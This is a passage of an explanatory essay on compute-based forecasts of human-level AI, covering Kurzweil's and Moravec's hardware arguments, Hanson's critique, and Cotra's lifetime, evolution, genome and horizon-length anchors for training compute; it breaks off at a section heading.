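Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, predicted human-level computers by 2029. The publisher of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* traces the prediction to his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The second book estimates that the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that he based most of his predictions on a chart showing that the computing speed a constant sum of money buys has risen 75-quadrillionfold in 81 years. That is 56 doublings, or about one every seventeen months.

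In the same interview he said that matching a human takes about a trillion calculations a second, ten thousand times fewer than the 10<sup>16</sup> in his 2005 book. He may have meant a trillion per dollar. The latest machine on his chart does 135 billion calculations a second per dollar, and three more doublings would bring that to a trillion before the end of the decade. At that rate, the computing power estimated in his book would cost $10,000.

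Kurzweil has kept his predicted date, and ZME Science quotes him calling it "conservative". According to the podcast network TWiT, experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 expected the same development to take a hundred years. Kurzweil now defines AGI as matching an expert in every field at once, which is much more than any one person can do.

### Computer power as the pacing factor

All these forecasts share an argument with four premises:

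1. A computer needs about *B* operations a second to do the brain's work.
2. Computing will keep getting cheaper until an affordable machine reaches *B*.
3. AI researchers will get such machines.
4. Once they have them, they will soon find the right programs.

An error in *B* has a limited effect on the forecast date while prices fall quickly. Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's 1998 paper, estimated *B* at 10<sup>16</sup> by counting signals between columns of cortical cells. That is a hundred times Moravec's figure, but it would delay parity by only seven years if computing power doubled every year. The price trend was more open to doubt. Engineers had warned in the mid-1970s and again in 1996 that chips were close to their limits, and Bostrom trusted the trend for only about fifteen more years.

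The forecast depends most on the premise about programs. Moravec supported it by claiming that computer power is "the pacing factor for AI", a view he drew partly from working on his vehicle. By his account, its program took several minutes to process each image, so he often needed hours to find out whether a change had helped, and he could not try ideas that would make the program ten times slower still. Faster machines would let researchers compare such ideas by experiment. He compared this to the history of flight, in which builders refined wings most effectively once they had engines strong enough to get a clumsy aeroplane into the air.

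By 1998 he also had historical evidence. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions a second) throughout, because spending on each machine fell as fast as computing got cheaper. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), AI laboratories used $10 million machines in the 1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to transcribe speech and drive vehicles across the country. Programs could read printed text well once common computers reached 10 MIPS, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS.

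Chess is a useful comparison because, while most of AI stalled, computer companies kept lending chess programmers their best machines and chess programs kept improving. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought this supported his figure, since Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

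John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, had suggested a more direct test in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). On Moravec's numbers, the brain applies about 1,000 operations to each image, so a PDP-10 should be able to process a single picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force could solve vision, he should have been able to demonstrate this, even if slowly. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, though he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase. Moravec's account of his own work partly answers McCarthy's argument, because a program that takes two days to process one picture is very hard to develop.

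### Hanson's challenge

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned the claim that AI progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer. If it does, he asked, why not fire most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers? He also suspected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and handwriting because they thought processor speed limited progress there, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Faster chess machines were not evidence about those problems.

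Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have made each a hundred times more powerful, putting it about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by this logic even a tenth of the funding, given to 1% of the researchers, would have sped up progress. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would matter more if a few researchers suddenly had vastly more computing, and that computer power set the pace only "under current circumstances". He largely agreed with Hanson about knowledge, and thought that human intuition requires terabytes of it as well as trillions of operations a second.

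Moravec also offered a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The workstations are fast enough in year 20. If the employer keeps only ten researchers and gives each a machine a hundred times as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 14, but he did not believe ten people could do all the necessary trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model still had to specify how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. If extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Computing therefore limits progress only while it is scarcer than the other things research needs, and Moravec had no measurement of how scarce each one was.

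Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, objected that speed is only one necessary condition and that a machine also needs the right structure. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while by his estimate AI computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good reason to expect AI to fail on computers that are too slow, but it doesn't show that speed alone is enough.

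### What happened to the hardware

The table gives the first supercomputer to pass each speed, and an early AI chip that reached it or came close.

| FLOP/s | Supercomputer | Single AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Nvidia V100, 2017, about $10,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | Roadrunner, 2008 | Nvidia H100, 2022, about $30,000 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | K computer, 2011 | Nvidia B200, 2024, on 4-bit numbers only |
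| 10<sup>17</sup> | Summit, 2018 | none |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic and AI chips reach their top speeds on numbers with far fewer bits. Supercomputers of this class cost around $100 million or more.

Moravec's forecast from the 1970s failed. A million PDP-10s would perform about 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, but the Cray 2, a leading supercomputer in the late 1980s, performed about 10<sup>9</sup>. His 1988 forecast for supercomputers came true early. Moravec reports that by 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and exceeded 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Bostrom was right about both of his bounds.

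A $1,000 machine as fast as the brain arrived roughly when Moravec's 1998 paper predicted. A writer for the Foresight Institute (2009) had expected it around 2020, and was surprised to find $500 graphics cards already doing a couple of trillion operations per second. At that price, Moravec's figure for the brain, 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, would have cost about $25,000. It costs $3,000 at the H100's price per operation, and less than $1,000 on Kurzweil's chart. However, Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions, and these chips are that fast only when they do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, which is what neural networks need. Whether the forecast was right also depends on his figure for the brain, since at Cotra's 10<sup>15</sup> the hardware still costs about $30,000 at the H100's price.

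### What happened to AI

Human-level AI did not arrive when supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed. Bostrom noted in October 2005 that Blue Gene/L had passed that estimate, but that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. He saw no major breakthrough in 2008 either. This is only weak evidence against Moravec's forecast, because he had expected AI researchers to wait for cheap machines.

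Moravec's forecasts for robots are a fairer test because they pair an ability with a modest amount of computing. He expected that by about 2010 robots as big as people, with 5,000 MIPS and roughly the mental power of a lizard, could be programmed for almost any simple chore. By 2009 a $500 graphics card was hundreds of times faster than 5,000 MIPS, but nobody could buy such a robot.

In 2017, when a single chip reached 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, AI programs could beat the best human Go players and label photographs well, but each program did only one narrow task. In 2022, when a chip reached 10<sup>15</sup>, language models could write fluent essays and short programs, but they still made elementary mistakes and could not carry out long projects on their own. The forecast of "AI around 2020" was therefore too early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used Moravec's forecast as a warning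 against this style of reasoning. Kurzweil's 2029 and Moravec's 2050 are still in the future. AI improved a great deal as computers got faster, which the pacing claim predicts, but the argument gives no way to calculate how long after parity human-level AI should come.

### Software from training

None of these forecasts had a measured trend for software. Bostrom took the problem seriously and guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, would work instead, because training time grew dramatically once a network had more than a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used backpropagation and far more computing power to train networks with many billions of parameters, without waiting for neuroscientists to discover how the brain learns.

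This weakens the objection that hardware is useless without software. A faster computer only helps people test their ideas when they write programs by hand, but in training the computer does much of the work of finding the program, so developers can get better software by spending money on computing. They now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In 1998, Moravec thought nobody would see a reason to invest that much in AI.

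Moravec foresaw that training and use would need different machines. A large computer at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would learn from large collections of examples, and the manufacturer would copy the result into every robot. If the robot's computer runs at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the factory computer runs at 10<sup>17</sup> and performs about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. But the retina calculation doesn't establish how long training would take or whether a thousand times the robot's speed would be enough, so a forecaster has to estimate the training compute separately.

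## Lifetime, evolution and genome as measures of training compute

The simplest way to turn the brain's speed into an amount of training compute is to multiply it by a length of time. Cotra does this for the years one person takes to grow up. She also does it for the history of nervous systems, adding up the computation of every animal alive at each moment, and gets a total 10<sup>17</sup> times larger. A third estimate, which falls between these two, bases a model's number of parameters on the size of the human genome.

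| Anchor | Quantity from biology | Her median requirement with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in one brain, from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, later raised to 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> bytes in one human genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |

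If effective compute grew by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, as in the invented example at the start, it would go from 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in about 17 years.

### One lifetime of learning

Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about 32 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, to grow from an infant to the peak of their productivity. At a brain speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, that comes to

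10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Counting computation from conception would barely change the figure. She explained the idea behind it in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. If developers could write down the algorithm by which a baby develops and learns, they wouldn't have to write down what an adult knows, because a computer could learn that with a childhood's worth of computation.

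In 2020 this was about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. By Epoch AI's count, Google passed it in 2022 with the language model PaLM, which took 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

Cotra thinks the true requirement would be well above 10<sup>24</sup> even if a lifetime were the right comparison. Existing models need far more experience than a child gets. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played for the equivalent of 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar for 10,000. None of these models was close to transformative.

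Cotra also draws on Paul Christiano's comparison of technology with nature. Human artifacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy in operation as their natural counterparts, but they cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Solar panels, for example, convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do but are far more expensive to produce. Brain FLOP/s resembles an artifact's energy use, while the computation of a lifetime resembles its manufacturing cost, so Cotra expects the larger ratio to apply to lifetime computation.

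Any inefficiency in a model's design also raises training compute in two ways. She expects a transformative model to need about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, ten times the brain's speed. Such a model would use more compute on each piece of data, and it would need more data because it would have more parameters. A tenfold increase in running compute therefore raises training compute about a hundredfold.

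Finally, babies may start with knowledge from evolution, such as a rough idea of what faces look like, how languages work, or where one object ends and the next begins. Developers might be able to build the same knowledge into a model, but they would use some computation either to find out how or to train the model to learn it.

Cotra multiplies the brain's computation over a lifetime by 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary, to get a median of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If a lifetime is the right anchor, she sees a 50% chance that this much would be enough, with a long tail of larger requirements. She then rules out amounts that companies could already afford, which moves the median to about 10<sup>28</sup>.

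She still considers the lifetime anchor unlikely to be right. It could be right if a model of only 10<sup>11</sup> or 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, learning from examples a few seconds long, were enough, but then engineers would have designed something a thousand or more times as efficient as the brain. Otherwise, a model as large as the brain would have to need far less data than the trend for existing models predicts, and she knew of no plausible way to achieve that quickly. She also argues that if $30 million to $1 billion could buy a transformative model, some company would already have paid for one.

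### The computation of all nervous systems

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in all animals at a typical moment. Almost all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other life, about 600 million years (roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds) ago.

She bases her estimate of the computation at each moment on nematodes, tiny worms of which 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. The human population is now large enough for its total computation to come close to that of the worms, but for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer humans or none. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) puts the human population below ten million before farming began.

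| Animals | Number alive | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Humans today | 7 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Humans before farming | under 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | under 10<sup>22</sup> |

Cotra assumes that the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has stayed about the same throughout. She therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode, with 10<sup>21</sup> of them alive at any time, and gets

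10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

The length of time is the most certain input. The number of worms alive over the past 600 million years is unknown, and even today's number is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The compute needed to simulate a simple nervous system is just as uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom started from insects instead. They assumed 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to account for other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. If simulating a neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s, as it does with a very simple model, a billion years of evolution comes to about 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP. That is 3,000 times Cotra's total, mainly because it includes about 30 times as many neurons and assumes about 30 times as much compute for each. More detailed neuron models would raise the total by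 up to seven orders of magnitude.

Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that neurons evolve only inside agents in a complex environment, and that simulating this environment could add many orders of magnitude. A later review of such criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimates the extra computation at from 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> to at least 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10<sup>41</sup>.

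How much this adds depends on how realistic the environment has to be. Simulating it down to the smallest particles would take far too much computation. Robots in the real world would avoid the need for a simulation, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the robots might take millions of years to repeat the important developments. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism is necessary. AI programs often learn in simple games or abstract mathematical worlds, and an environment built to reward reasoning might produce intelligence faster than a copy of nature would.

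Evolution was also an inefficient way to produce intelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Better learning brought little benefit where life was short and dangerous, and larger brains needed more energy everywhere. An engineer who bred programs for intelligence could avoid these inefficiencies. This might reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom know of no good way to narrow that range.

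Cotra adds that populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed. She also notes that machines already do a lot with a tiny fraction of this computation. If evolution ran at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, AlphaStar's entire training run used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals.

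These arguments would justify a median well below 10<sup>41</sup>, but Cotra leaves it there, while allowing a substantial chance that much less computation would be enough. She does so partly because she may have undercounted evolution's computation. Evolution was also shaping the precursors of neurons, and for the simplest animals, simulating the workings of their DNA might take more computation than simulating their few nerve cells. She admits that leaving the median unshifted is an "easy fudge" for omissions she had no time to estimate.

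### The genome as a parameter count

Evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than the brains they grow, rather than directly through all possible large brains. Cotra's genome anchor rests on the assumption that AI researchers could do the same by training a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Each position in the genome holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so a byte covers four positions. The whole genome comes to about 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> bytes. The model would still run at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of the model's activity that corresponds to one second of human thought.

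Cotra assumes that this model would have to acquire an ability that evolution selected for, such as learning new skills quickly. It might take years to find out whether one version of a model learns better than another, much as an animal's genes prove themselves only when it survives and reproduces. She calls the subjective time needed for an average training example the effective horizon length, and here she lets it range from one year to 32, with a typical value of about five years, or 1.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. With one example per parameter, the calculation is

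10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second × 1.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds × 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> examples ≈ 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP.

Her full calculation takes the number of examples from a formula fitted to existing models, and its median is about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>.

She doubts that researchers could design such a model within a few years. Each parameter would take part in about 13 million operations every subjective second, whereas a parameter in current networks takes part in roughly 1 to 100 per pass, with perhaps a few passes a second. A network with so few parameters would also need less training data, so researchers would probably already be using such designs if they were easy to find. To build one, they might have to learn how the genome directs the brain's growth, or invent something equally good without that knowledge. Today's training methods would then have to be able to search the space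 of such models, which nobody has shown.

She also tried the idea on a smaller problem, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She guessed that this would take a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, running at 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, and examples an hour long. As an ordinary neural network, it would need about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training, which she priced at $200 million. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If the genome sets the number of parameters, the training takes only

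10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> examples ≈ 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP,

or between two and three million dollars. Several groups had tried to train models that learn in this way, and by 2020 none had succeeded at anything so complex. At a price of $200 million that is no surprise, but at three million it counts against the genome anchor.

Cotra takes a weaker reading of the anchor more seriously. On this reading, developers would train an ordinary network mostly on short examples, and the size of the genome would indicate how many years-long examples they needed to add. Evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome, so there may be little that a model can learn only from years-long experience.

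### Whether training corresponds to a childhood or to evolution

The three anchors give such different answers because they rest on different assumptions about what the training of a neural network corresponds to. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an outer algorithm from an inner one. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is the learning procedure, which repeatedly edits an inner algorithm that takes the screen as input and chooses moves. In the history of the brain, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain's own algorithm was the inner one. But a brain also learns during its life, so one can equally well compare the learning procedure to a baby's brain and the trained Pac-Man player to an adult's skills.

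The best argument for the childhood comparison is that AI researchers invented backpropagation and the other standard learning procedures by thinking about the problem rather than by breeding millions of candidates. If they one day write a procedure as good as a baby's, the computer will only have to do the learning. Evolution's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would then correspond to the researchers' own thinking, which uses no training compute. The genome is also too small to contain an adult's knowledge. It holds about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, and a brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, so there is at most one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Much of what an adult knows, including any particular language, has to come from experience.

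A neural network starts training with random parameters, while a baby's brain is the result of a very long evolutionary search. Cotra thinks it unlikely that researchers will design a procedure that learns as efficiently as a person. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts every parameter by the same simple rule after each batch of data, and by 2020 decades of use had not made it much more efficient. People seem to learn more selectively, using reasoning and rules of thumb to decide what to change in response to new information. Other animals can also learn things their ancestors never needed, as when dogs learn to guide blind people after months of training. Cotra infers that natural selection was improving the ability to learn for hundreds of millions of generations. If researchers can't design this ability directly, training will have to find it. In this approach, called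 meta-learning, a simple outer procedure searches for a model that is itself a good learner, which is much closer to what evolution did.

GPT-3 was trained on a hundred lifetimes of text, which is consistent with both views. Someone who favours the childhood comparison can say that the learning procedure was inefficient and will improve, while someone who favours evolution can answer that the child only looks efficient because the count leaves out its ancestors' evolution.

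The lifetime total of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is too low if developers have to search for the learning algorithm a baby is born with, and the evolution total of 10<sup>41</sup> is too high if researchers can supply any large part of that algorithm. In Filan's interview, Cotra places the genome anchor halfway between the two, because developers would still have to search for the algorithm but could search far more efficiently than evolution. The estimates she gives most weight to also take a middle position. They assume that gradient descent can do the searching, and they use evolution only for the length of a generation, as a guide to how long a training example might have to last.

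### Whether evolution was lucky

Anyone who uses evolution to estimate the compute needed to produce intelligence assumes that evolution was reasonably likely to produce it. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom reply that our existence is poor evidence of how easily evolution could produce intelligence.

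They compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligent beings. Under Hard Intelligence, only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life does. In both cases, anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions for making an observation determine what the observer will see.

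It could make the evolution anchor far too low. If only one in a million planets that evolved neurons went on to produce human-level intelligence, a developer re-running evolution would need about a million attempts on average, which would raise the estimate from 10<sup>41</sup> to 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. Under Hard Intelligence, no computer could run enough attempts.

How much we can infer from our existence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss in which God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some chosen group. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed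 tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. If you also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence itself favours tails by the same factor, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption almost entirely removes the worry when applied to evolution. Non-hard Intelligence would produce about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us as Hard Intelligence would, so the assumption raises its relative odds by that factor. Even if the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone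 who initially gives any chance to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it does.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth favours neither hypothesis, because all evolved observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. Other facts about the history of life can still help distinguish between the hypotheses, because observers could have existed even if those facts were false.

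Some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, can bend wire into hooks to reach food. Selection effects explain why we find intelligence in our own ancestry, but not why we find so much of it in other lineages. Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to brains like a crow's.

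In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists possibilities that remain open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or there may be one very hard step between a crow or chimpanzee and a human. Alternatively, the lucky event may have come earlier, if the wormlike ancestor's nervous system happened to be unusually easy to extend. Nervous systems evolved only once, so all these animals share any luck involved in that. We can infer little from the absence of a second human-level species, because humans may have occupied the niche and driven competitors to extinction.

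The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose that intelligence requires several steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* is then proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion years left of a habitable period of about 5.5 billion, so intelligence appeared four fifths of the way through. Among planets where it appears at all, the share where it appears this early is

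(4/5)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For seven hard steps this is 21%, which Hanson also found by simulation. For a hundred steps it is about two in ten billion, so a long series of lucky accidents is very unlikely. Under the same model, probably at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

But the timing limits only the number of hard steps. Each could still be almost impossibly unlikely, because on the rare planets that succeed, a step with odds of one in a trillion takes about as long as one with odds of one in a hundred. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter used Earth's timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He reasoned that, before looking at the evidence, we have no idea how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and no reason to expect this to match the lifetime of a star. If it typically took much less time, we would expect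 to have appeared earlier, so it probably takes much longer, in which case most planets never evolve intelligence.

Whether evolutionary luck matters to an AI forecast depends on when it occurred. Developers don't have to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells, and Cotra's calculation starts with the first neurons, so improbable steps before then don't affect the 10<sup>41</sup> estimate. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence from octopuses and crows still moderately supports the evolutionary argument if most of the innovations that matter to AI came after nervous systems appeared.

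Selection effects are less of a problem for the lifetime anchor, because billions of children learn successfully, not just one lucky child. But the lifetime calculation leaves out the search for the algorithm that children learn with, and selection effects could still hide how hard that search was.

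## The cost of training a network as large as the brain

Cotra gives most weight to estimates that take only the brain's computing speed from biology. These avoid the question of whether a childhood or the whole of evolution counts as the brain's training. She supposes that developers build an ordinary neural network about as fast as the brain, and works out how much compute they would need to train it to be as good as the brain. Epoch AI remarks that this training doesn't correspond to any biological process.

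### From speed to number of parameters

As in her genome variant, Cotra assumes a model that uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process that many words. A model that used a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s and read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second would use the same FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

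To convert computing speed into a parameter count, Cotra starts with her range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass. She expects 0.1 to 10 passes a second to be enough. The brain's synapses receive spikes at rates in the lower part of that range, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and a fighter pilot's reaction time of a tenth of a second would require ten passes a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second would have between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> parameters. Cotra divides by about 30 and gets 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. She chose a ratio in the upper half of the range, on a log scale, because smaller models need less data, which gives developers a reason to use more computation per parameter.

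Some designs break the link between speed and size. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input through only some of its parameters, so it can have far more of them for the same amount of arithmetic. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton et al., 2023) suggests measuring the size of such models in FLOP per pass instead of parameters.

### The training formula

Cotra calculates the training compute as

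training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* *P*<sup>*α*</sup>.

*F* is the model's FLOP per subjective second and *P* is its number of parameters. The model needs *K* *P*<sup>*α*</sup> training examples. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds an average example takes, so *F* × *H* is the average compute spent on one example.

*K* and *α* are constants that describe how the data requirement grows with network size. Cotra uses *K* = 1,700 and *α* = 0.8, estimated from theory and existing models. Because *α* is below 1, a model with twice as many parameters needs only 74% more examples.

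For the video-game learner in the previous section, which has 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> parameters, the formula gives

10<sup>11</sup> × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

(Cotra's text has 10<sup>11</sup> where the number of parameters belongs, which would give 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but her total is correct for three billion parameters.)

### Three ranges for the horizon

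Cotra considers every value of *H* from one second to 32 years plausible for a model the size of the brain. She divides these values into three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and spreads her probability within each range evenly on a logarithmic scale. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for the middle *H* of each range, using *F* = 10<sup>16</sup>, *P* = 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> and the values of *K* and *α* above.

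| Range of *H*, in subjective seconds | Middle value | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Median in Epoch AI's summary | Formula with central values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 1 to 10<sup>3</sup> | 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Medium: 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> |
| Long: 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>37</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

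In the short range, an average example takes 32 seconds and costs 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Cotra's median therefore implies

10<sup>31</sup> / (3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> examples,

or one for every ten parameters. Together they amount to about 32 million years of experience.

The formula's central values give twenty times as much compute. Part of the reason may be that Cotra multiplies whole probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose two quantities are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100,000. Each has a median of 10, so the product of the medians is 100, but the median of their nine possible products is 100,000. The result is also very sensitive to *α*. With 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, lowering *α* from 0.8 to 0.74 cuts the data requirement by a factor of seven.

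This doesn't explain why her medians rise by a factor of about 3,000 from one range to the next. If every value of *H* becomes 1,000 times larger and nothing else changes, the median must rise by exactly the same factor. The most likely explanation is rounding. Medians of 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> would fit both her figures and Epoch AI's, because 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> is about halfway between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>32</sup> on a logarithmic scale and could be rounded to either.

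Cotra's description of the long range also contains a slip. She says the range starts at 8.8 hours, but a range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would span a factor of over 30,000, and its middle value would be about two months instead of the year she gives. The range has to start at 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days, as it does in Epoch AI's summary. Cotra released the report as a draft, and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux".

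### What effective horizon length measures

The effective horizon length is the average amount of data a model must process to tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model has helped. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, Cotra says the horizon can be longer when feedback is rare or unreliable, actions take a long time to have their effects, chance influences the outcome, or some important situations hardly ever come up.

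A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is a fraction of a second. Someone running a company may wait months or years to find out whether a decision was right. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, puts the horizon for running a company at up to eight orders of magnitude longer than the horizon for balancing a pole on one's hand.

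The formula assumes that training data grows in proportion to *H*, which is plausible in the simplest cases. For example, if a blank screen followed every frame of a video game, a model would need twice as many frames to learn the same thing.

### Why the examples might have to be long

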